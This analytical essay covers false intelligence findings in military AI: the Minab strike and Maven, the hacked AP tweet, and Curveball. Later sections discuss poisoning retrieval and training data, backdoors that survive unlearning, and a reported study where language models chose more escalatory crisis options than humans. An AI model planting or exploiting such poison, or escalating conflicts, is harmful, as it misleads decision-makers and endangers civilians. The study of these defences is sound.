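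A US intelligence analyst noticed the changes in 2019 and recorded them in a digital tool. The tool was not linked to the official database the military uses to develop targets, so the note never reached the commanders. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which relays reporting by the Los Angeles Times, adds that staff reviewed the building several times but nobody updated the database.

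That database, known as MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on people typing in changes. Its automated replacement is years late, and in 2020 the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, pointed out long-standing deficiencies. At least two other intelligence databases have never been connected to it. In Syria in the mid-2010s, some target data was 10 or 20 years old.

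Old imagery is only part of the explanation. The Decoder cites a New York Times report that the imagery used was seven years old, which would date it to about 2019. If the changes began almost a decade ago and were visible by 2019, even that imagery may have shown a school. An analyst trying to identify the building might have noticed this, but could have missed it while confirming the position of a known naval facility.

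### Why did repeated review not help?

Suppose, for illustration, that each review of a target has a 50% chance of catching a wrong entry. Four independent reviews would all miss it about 6% of the time (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5). But if all four reviewers start from the same database entry and look for reasons to change it, they may miss the error for the same reason, and the chance that all four miss it could stay close to 50%. The reported history of the Minab entry looks more like the second case.

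US procedure includes an optional step called target vetting, which checks whether the intelligence behind a target is accurate. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that it would be unthinkable for a commander to skip this step on the first day of a campaign. Central Command, which ran the operation, reviewed its targets beforehand, but it remains unclear whether it carried out this check. Either the safeguard was skipped, or the entry passed vetting, which would mean that vetting has the same weakness as the database.

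No one corrected the error before the missiles landed. Far fewer people had a reason to check again than with the Chinese ship, because a Revolutionary Guard naval facility was an ordinary target in a war with Iran and was one entry among many.

### Did AI cause the strike?

The false information was an old database entry, and no published evidence indicates that a model produced it. AI was involved later, when Central Command used the Maven Smart System to process intelligence and prioritise targets. According to The Decoder, Maven contained Anthropic's Claude model and suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day.

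The evidence does not support some early commentary that said software chose the school for the strike. The New Indian Express notes that the available reporting does not establish that an AI system made the decision. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, has maintained that people had the final say on what to attack and when. Former officials quoted by Livingstone also blamed people instead of AI.

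Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* reports that investigators found Central Command staff relied heavily on Maven and apparently expected it to identify stale or inconsistent intelligence. Palantir replied that other people are responsible for the data and for finding gaps in the intelligence, and that nothing points to a failure of its software.

Both statements could be true. The software may have worked as designed while its users assumed it made a check that it did not make. This would be an error of omission, like those of the students who missed events when their aid gave no alert. When no warning appears, users cannot tell from that whether the software checked the record. Both sides have an interest in where the blame falls, and the full investigation remains unpublished.

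Officials familiar with the investigation listed compressed timelines among the causes. Haste may explain why nobody caught the error that week, but the entry had already been wrong for years, which left plenty of time to correct it before the war.

The number of targets may matter more than the time spent on each. If one entry in 1,000 were as badly wrong as the one for Minab (an invented rate), a campaign with 50 targets would probably include no such errors, while the 13,000 targets that the Pentagon's chief digital officer counted over 38 days would include about 13. Faster software can therefore cause more mistaken strikes even if the error rate stays the same.

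Stale data can also cause harm without AI. In 1999 American aircraft accidentally bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three people. George Tenet, then director of the CIA, told Congress that the databases used to validate targets did not contain the embassy's correct location. He also said that an intelligence officer had raised doubts about the target before the strike. Much of the account of Minab would fit this case too, which is a reason not to blame Maven alone.

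### How good is the evidence about Minab?

The evidence for the strike is better than the evidence for the ship. Several large news organisations have reported on the strike, satellite images confirm that the site had changed, and there is an official investigation, although the public cannot read it. The reports also agree on the main point, which is that an analyst's 2019 note was in an unconnected tool.

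The reports agree partly because many of them rely on officials familiar with the same investigation. If the investigators misunderstood something, most of the reports would probably repeat it. The evidence is weakest on what Maven's users saw on their screens and what they believed the software had checked, which is what matters most here.

The US military had not officially acknowledged responsibility when The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* appeared in September, although a UN fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to hold the United States directly responsible. According to the article, Central Command has tightened its targeting procedures and now uses more AI to verify intelligence. Whether that would have saved the school depends on what the software checks. It could have flagged the old entry if it compares new images with the record, but it might have passed the entry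 again if it only checks that the record is complete and consistent.

### The false Associated Press tweet

On 23 April 2013, shortly after 1 p.m. in New York, the Twitter account of the Associated Press (AP) falsely reported that there had been two explosions at the White House and that Barack Obama was injured. Hackers had taken over the account after AP staff received a disguised email intended to steal their passwords. A group called the Syrian Electronic Army, which supported Syria's president Bashar al-Assad, claimed responsibility, and US prosecutors later charged two of its alleged members over the hoax.

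The Dow Jones index of leading American shares fell by about 143 points, or 1%, in roughly two minutes. Reuters estimated that the companies in the broader S&P 500 index temporarily lost $136.5 billion in value. AP staff announced that the account had been hacked, and the White House spokesman said the president was fine. Prices were back near their earlier level about six minutes after the tweet.

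This was a deliberate falsehood, and machines helped make its effect large. Some trading firms used programs that scanned news and social media for words such as "explosion" and sold shares within a fraction of a second. It is uncertain how much of the fall these programs caused, because people sold too, and other programs react to falling prices without reading any news. Some firms that normally offer to buy may also have withdrawn their offers, which would have made prices fall further. The speed of the fall suggests that automation played a large part, but it doesn't show how much each of these factors contributed.

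The trading programs sold without an analyst assessing the tweet or a reviewer approving the sale, both of which are steps in the intelligence path. The hackers falsified something the software read, as the author of a planted article does, and used a stolen account that people trusted. They did not attack the software itself. The case is good evidence that a false input can make an automated system act within seconds, but it shows little about what happens when a person has to agree first.

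### Why did the market recover so quickly?

Within minutes, thousands of people could learn from several independent sources that the claim was false. Reporters were in the White House when the tweet appeared, and they and everyone in the surrounding streets would have noticed an explosion. Neither the AP's own news service nor other news agencies had reported one.

Investors also had a reason to correct the error. A trader who knew the report was false could buy shares at a 1% discount and sell them a few minutes later, and each purchase pushed the price back up. Few people in an intelligence service gain anything comparable by showing that a colleague's paper is wrong.

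Despite the reversal, anyone who sold at the bottom and bought back later lost money. But the index could recover because a fall in prices does not destroy the companies, whereas nothing could undo the strike on Minab.

The missile-base case differs on almost every point. No reporters stand outside the base, and cloud may hide it for days. The rival government would deny moving any launchers whether or not it had, so its denial is weak evidence. The White House spokesman's denial was stronger evidence because a serious injury to the president would have been very hard to hide. A falsehood about the launchers could therefore last for weeks, although it would probably take longer to have any effect.

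### From accidents to attacks

The table sets the incidents against the four steps from the start.

| | Chinese ship | Minab | AP tweet |
|---|---|---|---|
| What made the information false? | A chatbot's error | An outdated database entry | Hackers |
| Who accepted it? | An analyst, then commanders | Target planners | Trading programs and traders |
| Did it pass review? | Yes, or there was none | Apparently several times | There was none |
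| Did action come before correction? | Preparations did, the boarding did not | Yes | Yes, for a few minutes |

No column contains both an attacker and an analyst, but the later steps do not depend on why the information is false. If someone had planted a web page with false details of the ship's cargo, and the chatbot had used it to reach the same conclusion, the analyst would have sent out the same report and the same commanders would have prepared to board. The accident therefore shows that a false chatbot answer could lead to a military response involving aircraft at that time, whether or not an attacker had caused it.

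CNN's story does not show how often false findings get past analysts and reviewers and influence decisions. Calculating that rate requires knowing how many false findings they stopped, which services do not publish. If chatbots gave military analysts 20 false findings of similar importance that spring and one led to aircraft in the air, the rate was 5%, but if there were 2,000 such findings, it was 0.05%.

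Even a precise accident rate would not show how often attacks succeed, because an attacker must first produce the false output that an accident starts with. Suppose 5% of false findings get as far as military preparations. If an attacker has a 1% chance of creating a suitable false finding, one attempt in 2,000 gets that far. If the chance is 50%, one in 40 does. The attack experiments are the only public evidence of what that chance is.

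The 5% rate would also be different for deliberate attacks. Attackers can choose a plausible falsehood and time it for a tense week, which should help them get past the analyst. But they usually want one particular decision, such as moving a brigade towards one border, while the known accidents are the few that got through from a large number of errors about all kinds of subjects. The first difference would raise the rate and the second would lower it, and no public evidence shows which effect is larger.

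Publicity may also change the rate. Anyone who read CNN's story knows that a claim about nuclear cargo can prompt US forces to act, and is more likely to do so in a standard format. US commanders have read the story too, and are presumably more suspicious of such reports than they were in the spring.

Some known accidents may have been attacks that a service recorded as ordinary mistakes. To find hidden instructions or a planted page, investigators would need a record of all the model's inputs. Nothing suggests that anyone tampered with the information about the ship or the school.

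Evidence that states want to attack machine learning systems is easier to find than evidence that they can. *To China's War Planners, AI is Just Another Thing to Deceive* (Singer and Graham, 2025) describes how China's armed forces train for what they call counter-AI warfare. Troops learn to change how vehicles appear to cameras, radar and heat sensors, and to feed an opponent's systems poisoned data or swamp them with noise. Their leaders also drill them to notice when their own machines are wrong, so they seem to expect similar attacks from others. Singer and Graham describe training and intentions, but don't report how often these methods succeed against a real opponent.

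## Why is a false finding hard to withdraw?

Officials stopped the boarding of the Chinese ship by cancelling one operation, but the report behind it had already circulated. To contain a false finding, a service has to notice that something is wrong, trace everything that people and software derived from the finding, correct those who relied on it, and repair the system that produced it. Each task depends on the one before, so a service that traces the error badly will leave some readers uncorrected.

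### Most alarms are false

Suppose a service screens the documents that its language model reads. The detector catches 95% of poisoned documents and wrongly flags 1% of clean ones, and one document in 10,000 is poisoned. In a million documents, the detector would on average catch 95 poisoned documents, miss 5, and wrongly flag 9,999 clean ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
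| Poisoned | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Clean | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |

Only 95 of the 10,094 alarms are right, or about 0.9%. As with the Patriot alarms, a small error rate produces mostly false alarms when the threat is rare. If each alarm takes ten minutes to check, checking them all takes about 1,680 hours, roughly a year's work for one person. Someone who checks 100 alarms has a 39% chance of finding no poison, and might reasonably conclude that the detector is broken.

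A second detector helps if it looks for something different from the first. If it has the same error rates and its errors are independent of the first one's, running the flagged documents through it leaves about 90 poisoned documents and 100 clean ones, so nearly half of the documents still flagged are poisoned. If it works like the first detector, it will flag most of the same clean documents.

Screening also works much better on material that someone already has a reason to doubt. Suppose the attacker has concentrated on the missile base and poisoned 5% of the documents about it. Then 83% of the alarms about documents on the base are correct. But staff will narrow the search to the base only if they already suspect something there.

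These figures assume that the detector catches 95% of whatever the attacker produces, but developers can measure that rate only on attacks they know about. According to Hershkovitz, poisoned samples designed to look valid are hard for screening tools to detect. Audits of finished models are expensive and may miss small distortions in important places.

### Why an attack looks like an ordinary mistake

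Suppose the analyst opens the satellite image and counts six launchers where the classifier counted eighteen. She now knows that the classifier's count is wrong, but not why. Snow, tarpaulins or an unfamiliar type of fuel truck could have caused the error. Such errors are common and attacks are presumably rare, so an engineer will usually be right to log a fault, add the image to the training data and move on. If an attack caused the error, the same routine would close the case without uncovering it.

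Standard accuracy tests don't settle the question either. *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a talk from the US government's Sandia National Laboratories (Kegelmeyer, 2023), describes a face recognition model whose parameters researchers had edited. It identified new photographs of the actor Morgan Freeman as Scarlett Johansson 91.51% of the time, but was still 99.35% accurate overall. If a test set of 10,000 photographs included ten of Freeman, the sabotage would lower the score by about 0.1 percentage points. A classifier that miscounts at only one missile base would be just as hard to detect.

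Checking the original data helps only if the data is intact. Kegelmeyer also described an attack in which malware inside a hospital's network adds convincing signs of lung cancer to a chosen patient's scan. A doctor who checks the scan would see them too. Other attacks need little or no access to the victim's network, as Lohn points out, so they leave no break-in to investigate.

Later events may not expose the error. If the minister sends a brigade to the border and the rival doesn't attack, the government can conclude that the brigade deterred an attack, and record the false count as a successful warning.

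### Finding everything derived from it

Suppose the service discovers the false count a month late. By then, three products have used it directly, each of those has fed three more, and so on for four rounds in all, giving 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 = 120 derived products. A withdrawal notice that reaches 90% of them leaves 12 in use. If each of the 12 feeds three more before anyone finds it, 36 new products will contain the error after the withdrawal.

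The 90% figure applies only if the service has a complete list and can contact every author directly. Without a list, each office has to pass the notice on to the offices it supplied. If each handover works 90% of the time, the notice reaches on average 2.7 of the first 3 products, 7.3 of the next 9, 19.7 of the next 27 and 53.1 of the last 81. About 83 of the 120 products are corrected and 37 are not. Most of the 37 are among the last 81, which are also likely to include the briefings for ministers.

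A text search for "eighteen launchers" would find the papers that repeat the phrase but miss the economist's estimate of factory output and a sentence about the rival's increasingly aggressive posture, although both depend on the count. Even an author who receives the notice may not know whether her conclusion still holds. If one of her ten sources was false, she has to redo the analysis to find out, and deleting the reference while leaving the conclusion alone takes much less time.

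### A fabrication notice that failed

Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US intelligence agencies claimed that Iraq had mobile laboratories for making biological weapons. Inspectors found none after the war. A presidential commission led by Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb investigated the failure, and its account of two human sources shows in unusual detail how withdrawing a false finding can go wrong.

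One source had links to the Iraqi National Congress, an exile group that wanted to remove Saddam Hussein. In early 2002 he told the human-intelligence branch of the Defense Intelligence Agency that Iraq had decided in 1996 to build mobile laboratories. The CIA and an allied service soon judged that he was making things up, and in May the branch issued a fabrication notice, which warns other agencies that a source has invented his reports.

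In July his information was back in finished intelligence. In October it appeared in a National Intelligence Estimate, a joint assessment by the US intelligence agencies, and the CIA also used it in the president's daily brief. The commission found that the branch had issued the notice but had not recalled the reports. An analyst searching the files for mobile laboratories could presumably find the report without seeing the notice. In February 2003 Secretary of State Colin Powell relied on the same source in a speech to the UN Security Council, and nobody told him about the notice.

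The other source, code-named Curveball, was far more important. A foreign intelligence service questioned him and passed his claims to the same branch, which distributed about 100 reports from him. The branch did not try to check whether he was reliable, because it saw its role as passing reports on and thought that checking was the analysts' job. The analysts had no access to him, so they could judge only whether his story was detailed, consistent and technically possible.

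The Los Angeles Times article *Intelligence Analysts Whiffed on a ‘Curveball’* reports that the estimate based its claim that Iraq "has" biological weapons almost exclusively on Curveball. The estimate attributed its account of the mobile laboratories to multiple sources, but the three besides Curveball had supplied only one report each. A reader who learned that one of the four sources was a fabricator would have thought that three-quarters of the evidence remained, when nearly all the evidence came from Curveball, whom the agencies had not vetted.

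Satellite images showed a wall across the route that Curveball's trailers supposedly took. Analysts dismissed this and speculated that Iraq had put up a temporary wall to deceive US intelligence. In autumn 2002 a representative of the foreign service told a CIA division chief that Curveball might be a fabricator. At a heated meeting in December, the lead analyst defended Curveball and apparently prevailed. The official who had called the meeting later said he looked to her for answers because she was the master of the case. Her knowledge was a good reason to consult her, but she was judging objections to a source she had already accepted.

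Nobody passed the doubts on to Powell. The division chief recalled warning the CIA's deputy director shortly before the speech, but the deputy director didn't remember this and said he would never have let the information through if he had known.

After the invasion, US-led forces found two trailers that a CIA assessment described as probable plants for producing biological agents. When officials showed Curveball photographs of the trailers, he identified parts like those he had described, so a source whose honesty was in question had in effect helped to confirm his own story. Investigators later concluded that the trailers were almost certainly built to make hydrogen. The Los Angeles Times' *How U.S. Fell Under the Spell of 'Curveball'* reports that the CIA did not admit the error until May 2004, 14 months after the invasion, and punished in-house critics who had proof that Curveball had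 lied.

### Was Iraq a deliberate attack on analysis?

The Iraq case may be the closest known example of a deliberate falsehood passing through analysts and reviewers into a major decision, although it involved no machine learning. In *Misinformed*, Ferguson (2023) interprets the exiles' stories as a successful foreign disinformation campaign. He argues that most earlier research treated the episode as an American failure and paid too little attention to the people who exploited it.

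The evidence for a coordinated campaign is weaker for Curveball than for the INC's own defectors. WordDisk's *Iraq Intelligence Commission* notes that the commission found at least two of those defectors were fabricators, but found no evidence that the INC or anyone else was directing Curveball. He may have lied for his own benefit. One CIA officer observed that he was more forthcoming while he needed help with resettlement. Ferguson himself says disinformation explains only part of the public case for war, so the false reports do not prove that a deception caused the invasion.

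It is disputed whether the INC source lied for an organisation or for himself, but his reports needed to be recalled either way, and the withdrawal failed.

### Beliefs that outlast their evidence

Even if the service recalls every report, people remember what they read and may keep relying on it, which psychologists call the continued influence effect. In a 1994 experiment by Hollyn Johnson and Colleen Seifert, participants read a series of messages about a warehouse fire. One message said a closet had contained oil paint and gas cylinders, and a later one said the closet had been empty. Participants generally remembered the correction, yet many still used the paint and gas to explain features of the fire, such as the thick smoke. They did so less when a message gave arson as another cause.

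A 1975 experiment by Lee Ross, Mark Lepper and Michael Hubbard suggests one reason for this. They asked students to tell real suicide notes from fake ones and gave them invented scores. Even after the researchers revealed that the scores were false, students who had received high scores rated their own ability higher than students who had received low scores rated theirs. The students had probably thought of reasons why they were good or bad at the task, and those reasons didn't depend on the scores. An analyst who has spent a week explaining why the rival would triple its launchers has also produced reasons that will remain after the count is withdrawn.

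Corrections work better on sceptical readers. Stephan Lewandowsky and colleagues studied retracted news reports about the Iraq war. Germans and Australians tended to stop believing reports they knew had been retracted, while Americans often did not. Suspicion about the official reasons for the war seemed to explain the difference. Intelligence services train analysts to be suspicious, which gives some hope, but the Iraq analysts had that training too, and they doubted the satellite image of the wall.

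These experiments used students and members of the public, who had no professional reason to get the answer right, so the size of the effect in an intelligence service is unknown. The results suggest that "The base holds six launchers, and the classifier mistook twelve fuel trucks for launchers" is probably more effective than "Disregard the count of eighteen", which leaves readers without an explanation for the angry speeches and other signs they had connected with the count. But the service can write the first version only if it has found out what was really there.

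A correction should not always return the analyst to her original view. In the earlier example, one report of a build-up raised her estimate from 5% to 24%. If the report was an ordinary error, she should go back to 5%. If someone falsified it, the falsification may itself be evidence about the rival's plans, depending on who was responsible, and the service may not know who that was.

### Can engineers remove the poison from a model?

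The repair depends on how the attacker got in. If a planted article misled a model that searches a document store, staff can delete the article, although copies may survive on other websites. The effect of poisoned training data is harder to remove because it is spread over many parameters. Lohn warns that engineers often cannot patch a flaw in a model the way they would in ordinary software.

The most thorough repair is to delete the poisoned data and retrain the model from scratch. For a large model this is slow and very expensive, and a service that bought its model from a company usually can't do it. Machine unlearning methods are cheaper and adjust an existing model so that it behaves as if it had never been trained on certain data. Researchers developed many of them for privacy law, which may require a company to remove a person's data.

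In *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2024) tested eight of these methods on a classifier that sorts small pictures into ten categories and a language model with 355 million parameters that judges whether film reviews are positive. They poisoned between 1.5% and 2.5% of the training data, then gave each method a complete list of the poisoned examples and up to a tenth of the computing used in the original training. None of the eight consistently matched retraining.

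Further training on clean data worked fairly well against crude poisoning, which lowers overall accuracy. With 750 poisoned pictures, it raised the classifier's accuracy from 81.7% to 87.7%, compared with 89.2% after retraining. But it usually failed against targeted poisoning, which causes errors on chosen pictures, even though the model's overall accuracy looked good. An attacker who wants to influence a particular decision would use targeted poisoning.

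Pawelczyk and colleagues proposed two reasons for the failures. The first is that poisoned examples move a model's parameters further than the same number of ordinary examples do, so a small amount of computation isn't enough to move them back. The second is that clean examples adjust the parameters only along certain directions, and the shift caused by the poison was nearly at right angles to those, so training on clean data barely reduced it. The team tested both ideas on much simpler models, so they are plausible but unproven for large language models.

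The usual test of unlearning was also misleading. It checks whether an outsider can tell from a model's behaviour that it was trained on a particular example. Most of the methods did well on this test even though the effects of the poison remained. A service that relied on the test might label a compromised model clean and return it to use.

### When the service finds only part of the poison

A real defender would rarely have the complete list of poisoned examples that Pawelczyk and colleagues supplied. *Corrective Machine Unlearning* (2024) found, in experiments with 1% of the training data poisoned, that even retraining worked poorly when the defender had identified 80% of the poisoned examples or fewer. Schoepf and Foster (2024) explain in *Potion* that the unidentified examples put the trigger back into the new model.

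If an attacker had planted 1,250 documents and the service found 80% of them, 250 would remain, which was enough for the simple backdoor in Anthropic's experiments. Finding most of the poisoned documents therefore does not necessarily remove most of the danger, although a subtler backdoor might need more than 250.

Selective synaptic dampening did much better. It weakens the parameters that matter most to the known poisoned examples, and it removed one common type of backdoor when the defender knew only 10% of the poisoned examples. In the same experiments, it did not help against another kind of manipulation. Schoepf and Foster developed a version that cut the average loss of model accuracy from 5.68% to 1.41%.

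### Newer evidence on repair

*MUBox* (2025) found that the success of unlearning varies greatly with the type and setting of the attack. *Erase or Hide?* (2025) tested whether unlearning lasts by making a 3-billion-parameter language model forget a set of facts, until it answered none of the questions about them correctly. The model was then trained further on 1,000 ordinary instructions, and with most of the unlearning methods the facts came back. A service that regularly updates a repaired model might therefore undo the repair. Unlearning can also strengthen an attack. *When Forgetting Triggers Backdoors* (2025) describes one whose success rate in some cases more than doubled after the model's owner unlearned clean data.

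*Position* (2026), a critique of how researchers use the term "unlearning", concludes that existing methods still often fail to remove the effects of poisoning. It cites the experiments by Pawelczyk and colleagues as evidence, so it does not independently confirm their findings.

*Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (Huang, Puri and colleagues, 2026) reports the most encouraging recent result. It studies a defender who suspects a backdoor but doesn't know its trigger. The defender first trains a second backdoor with a known trigger into the model, then trains the model to behave normally when that trigger appears, hoping this will also remove the unknown backdoor.

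In 115 experiments on a model with 8 billion parameters, the first step erased about 56% of the original backdoors, and the second removed nearly all the rest. The original attack succeeded less than 5% of the time in 35 of the 40 runs that the team reported individually. When the attacker had installed several backdoors together, the first step erased only about 36% of them. After the repair, the model behaved normally, but its internal calculations still showed traces of the original trigger.

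These results weaken the claim that a backdoor is permanent. But the researchers planted the backdoors themselves, so they could use the original triggers to check whether the repair worked. A service that doesn't know the trigger can't run that check. The backdoors in the study also caused definite actions, such as deleting a file or transferring money. It is unknown whether the method would remove a tendency to overstate the number of launchers at one base.

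### Keep using the system or switch it off?

Suppose that during a crisis, the service discovers that someone may have tampered with its classifier. Engineers would take three weeks to investigate, and the minister needs an answer tonight. Analysts may pass on another false count if they keep using the classifier, but without it they may miss a real build-up among thousands of images that nobody has time to open.

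A simple calculation shows what the choice depends on. Let *p* be the chance that the classifier is compromised, *B* the benefit of using it during the crisis if it is sound, and *C* the harm it would cause if it is compromised. Keeping it makes sense if

(1 − *p*) × *B* > *p* × *C*.

If a compromised classifier would do four times as much harm as a sound one does good, the service should switch it off once *p*, the probability that it is compromised, exceeds 20%. At 25%, the classifier is probably sound, but the service should still switch it off. The attacker can therefore deprive the service of a working classifier without changing any of its outputs, by raising the service's estimate of *p* from 10% to 25%.

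As an intermediate option, analysts could keep the classifier but count the launchers themselves in every image it flags. This is practical for one base over a few days, but hardly for every base the service watches. It also protects only against false alarms, not against launchers the classifier misses. Hershkovitz advises organisations to assume that some poisoning will occur and to prepare procedures for working with uncertain systems. A service that waits until a crisis to consider the question will probably base its choice on whichever error it made last time.

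### What an attacker gains from doubt

Hershkovitz notes that dormant poison leaves defenders unsure whether a system is clean. They can't easily prove that it is, and the attacker may benefit from this uncertainty even if the poison never works. Planting a few hundred documents takes little work, and falsely claiming to have planted them takes even less, but checking a model, its training data and a month of assessments could occupy a large team.

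The November 2026 breach of the CIA's open-source system could have a similar effect even if the intruders altered nothing, because analysts may still doubt what they collected from it. They could spend time rechecking all of it, or avoid the system and lose a source that may be sound.

Doubt also gives people an excuse to reject findings they dislike. A minister who doesn't want to send a brigade can say that someone may have hacked the classifier, and for a while nobody can prove otherwise. An analyst who has had to withdraw a paper may return to counting by hand while another office keeps using the same tool. The two offices' results will then differ for reasons unrelated to the rival. Managers may discourage staff from reporting problems that threaten a system the leadership has promoted. The CIA's treatment of Curveball's critics suggests that this can happen with a human source, and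 an expensive system has at least as many defenders.

This strategy has limits. An attacker who reveals a real backdoor can no longer use it, and one who keeps making false claims will eventually lose credibility. Some doubt also helps the service, because analysts who check more originals are harder to deceive. The attacker gains most from doubt that is too vague to investigate and comes when the service has no time to look into it.

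### What digital records make easier

Tracing can be much easier with software than it was in the Iraq case, where the CIA couldn't interview Curveball until a year after the invasion, as the Los Angeles Times reported. If the service has kept the prompt, the documents and the version of the model, engineers can produce the summary again with and without the suspect article and see whether the build-up disappears. They would have to repeat this many times, because a language model's answers vary. They can't run the same test on an analyst's past judgement, because they can't remove a report from her memory.

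Digital links between documents would also make false findings easier to withdraw. If they raised the reliability of each handover from 90% to 99%, about four of the 120 derived products in the example would stay uncorrected, instead of 37. A shared document store could also hide a withdrawn report from every search at once, which the Defense Intelligence Agency's branch failed to do in 2002.

But the records have to exist and be linked to each other. The 2019 note about the Minab school never reached the target database, even though it was digital too. Logs don't cover what a minister remembers from a spoken briefing, and an ally may not share its logs. If a company owns the model, the version that wrote the summary may no longer be available when someone investigates.

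Attackers could target a fast withdrawal system. Suppose the rival really does move eighteen launchers to the base and the classifier counts them correctly. An attacker who can issue a convincing withdrawal notice could remove the warning from every office within minutes. The service would have to check withdrawals as carefully as findings, which would make the system somewhat slower.

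## Can an attack on analysis push states towards conflict?

Suppose the minister believes the software's false count of eighteen launchers and sends a brigade to the border. The rival's analysts see the brigade in satellite photographs. They know that their base holds only six launchers, so they see no defensive reason for the brigade, and their government may send troops to oppose it.

Strategists call such intensification escalation. *Impact of Military Artificial Intelligence on Nuclear Escalation Risk* (Chernavskikh and Palayer, SIPRI, 2025) distinguishes three kinds. Escalation is deliberate if a state intends it, inadvertent if the state did not expect its action to escalate the conflict, and accidental if it results from a mistaken or unauthorised act. The minister's deployment of the brigade is inadvertent escalation, because the minister meant to prevent a war.

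In a policy brief for CSET, *Reducing the Risks of Artificial Intelligence for Military Decision Advantage* (2023), Hoffman and Kim linked each kind of escalation to a failure of AI. Interfering with a rival's AI systems could cause accidental escalation by setting off unforeseen failures that cascade. Insecure or badly trained systems could give leaders false information that leads them to escalate inadvertently. A state that discovers someone has compromised its systems might escalate deliberately if war seems close, because it no longer knows which of its forces it can rely on. Hoffman and Kim also describe a dilemma: leaders want AI because it reduces their uncertainty about the battlefield and the enemy's intentions, but the AI may fail in ways they can't predict, which creates new uncertainty.

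### A false warning prompts action

How far a government goes on a false warning depends on what it could lose by waiting. Let *p* be the chance that the rival is about to attack, *S* the losses the state avoids by acting first if the attack is real, and *W* the harm it causes by acting if no attack was coming. Acting first makes sense if

*p* × *S* > (1 − *p*) × *W*.

Moving a brigade does fairly little harm if the rival planned nothing. If *S* is nine times *W*, the minister should move it once *p* exceeds 10%. Starting a war by mistake is much worse, and if *W* is four times *S*, a first strike makes sense only if *p* exceeds 80%. In the earlier example, one report of a build-up raised the analyst's estimate to 24%, which is high enough to justify moving the brigade but far too low to justify a strike.

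A state that might lose its ability to fight back has a lower threshold for a strike. If *S* is four times *W*, the threshold drops to 20%, and the same false report would be enough to cross it. HCSS's *Deterring or Spiralling* (2025), a study by a research centre in The Hague, calls this pressure to strike "use-them-or-lose-them".

The pressure differs between countries. According to SIPRI, Russia and the United States keep nuclear missiles ready to launch within minutes of a warning, while China and India usually store their warheads apart from the launchers in peacetime and would need longer to launch. India and Pakistan are neighbours, so a missile fired by either would reach the other quickly. SIPRI expects large and varied nuclear forces to remain able to survive a first strike but thinks smaller ones may become more vulnerable. A false warning is therefore probably most dangerous for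 a state with few weapons, a nearby enemy and a policy of firing early.

Suppose the rival's analysts had also put the chance of an attack at 5%, and the brigade is as strong a sign to them as the launcher report was to the minister's analyst. Their estimate also rises to 24%, so their government sends twelve more launchers to the base, bringing the total to eighteen. Anyone who then checks the classifier against a new image will conclude that it was right.

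Software that recommends responses may add to the pressure towards conflict even if nobody has tampered with it. SIPRI cites a 2024 study in which language models often chose more escalatory options than human participants did in fictional crises. It is unclear why, because the models' reasoning is opaque.

### A real warning is missed or disbelieved

An attacker who hides twelve launchers instead of inventing them can also make conflict more likely. The minister does nothing and the border stays quiet for a while, but a government that expects its preparations to go unseen has more reason to attack. Saltini (2024), in *Navigating cyber vulnerabilities in AI-enabled military systems*, gives the example of altering drone images to disguise a mobile missile launcher.

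A minister may also reject a true warning because the same classifier was wrong last month. But distrust has prevented disasters too. SIPRI cites Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer who chose not to report a nuclear alarm that turned out to be false. His doubts would have been a grave mistake if the missiles had been real, so his case supports giving officers the means to check a warning more than it supports disbelief in general.

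A state may lose some of its power to deter attacks even if nobody tampers with its AI systems. *Adversarial artificial intelligence* (RAND Europe, September 2026), commissioned by the British foreign ministry, analyses five scenarios in which someone attacks AI systems in the armed forces or in critical national infrastructure. RAND's project page, *Implications for strategic stability of attacks on military AI systems*, gives the main findings. British defence becomes less credible to adversaries and allies if they merely believe that British AI systems are vulnerable. Attacks on AI systems may also give an advantage to whoever strikes first, because they can tip the balance in favour of the offence.

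A rival may be wrong to believe that it can deceive a surveillance system. The drone tests by Zhang and colleagues suggest that hiding vehicles from a real system is much harder than fooling a model in a laboratory. A rival that has read only the laboratory results might start a war expecting its vehicles to stay hidden, when the other side has seen the attack coming. Scenarios like RAND's can reveal such possibilities, but not how often they would occur.

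### Spying looks like preparation for war

An intruder who can copy files from an intelligence system may also be able to change them. The service that finds the intruder often can't tell whether they came to read its reports or to falsify its warnings before an attack.

The service should worry less about an intrusion if similar ones are common in peacetime. Suppose, using invented rates, that a rival breaks into open-source systems in 60% of quiet months and in 90% of months before an attack. Discovering such a break-in should raise the estimated chance of an attack from 5% to only about 7%. If the rival breaks into missile-warning systems in 1% of quiet months and in 30% of months before an attack, finding an intruder there should raise the same estimate to about 61%. A spy who wants only information can therefore cause great alarm by breaking into a system that is rarely targeted in peacetime.

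The service may also wrongly believe there was an intruder, or be wrong about who sent them. RAND found that ordinary malfunctions are hard to tell from attacks and attackers are hard to identify, which creates opportunities for miscalculation and mistrust. Attribution gets harder still as the necessary methods become available to groups other than states. An armed group or a third country might even want the two neighbours to fight, and could try to provoke them with little effort by falsifying a launcher count.

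In principle, having more possible culprits should make each government slower to blame its rival. It may not in a crisis, because officials who have spent weeks worrying about one enemy already suspect it.

### The attack affects systems its author did not target

Strategists use the term entanglement for military equipment that serves both nuclear and conventional forces. SIPRI mentions US early-warning satellites, which detect nuclear and non-nuclear attacks, and Russia's Iskander system, whose missiles can carry either kind of warhead. If someone interferes with such a satellite to gain an advantage in a conventional battle, the satellite's owner may conclude that a nuclear strike is coming. RAND likewise warns in its study that an attack on conventional command systems might accidentally reach nuclear ones.

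Saltini describes a more indirect route, in which AI-enabled surveillance feeds information to nuclear command. Even a nuclear system that contains no AI could then receive a false picture of an imminent threat. She also discusses a severe case in which failures spread through networked conventional forces until the state can no longer defend itself with them, and its leaders consider a limited nuclear strike as a last resort. Many steps would all have to occur for this to happen.

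Poisoned data is even harder to confine. Homeland Security Newswire's *The Data Is the Target* notes that military systems increasingly mix secret information with commercial and public data. A service that poisons an opponent's data may want only to fool a targeting system, but the attack could also cause economic losses, harm to civilians or escalation. In the missile-base case, a planted article about troop movements might mislead the intended ministry, its allies, and perhaps the attacker's own analysts if nobody has told them it is false.

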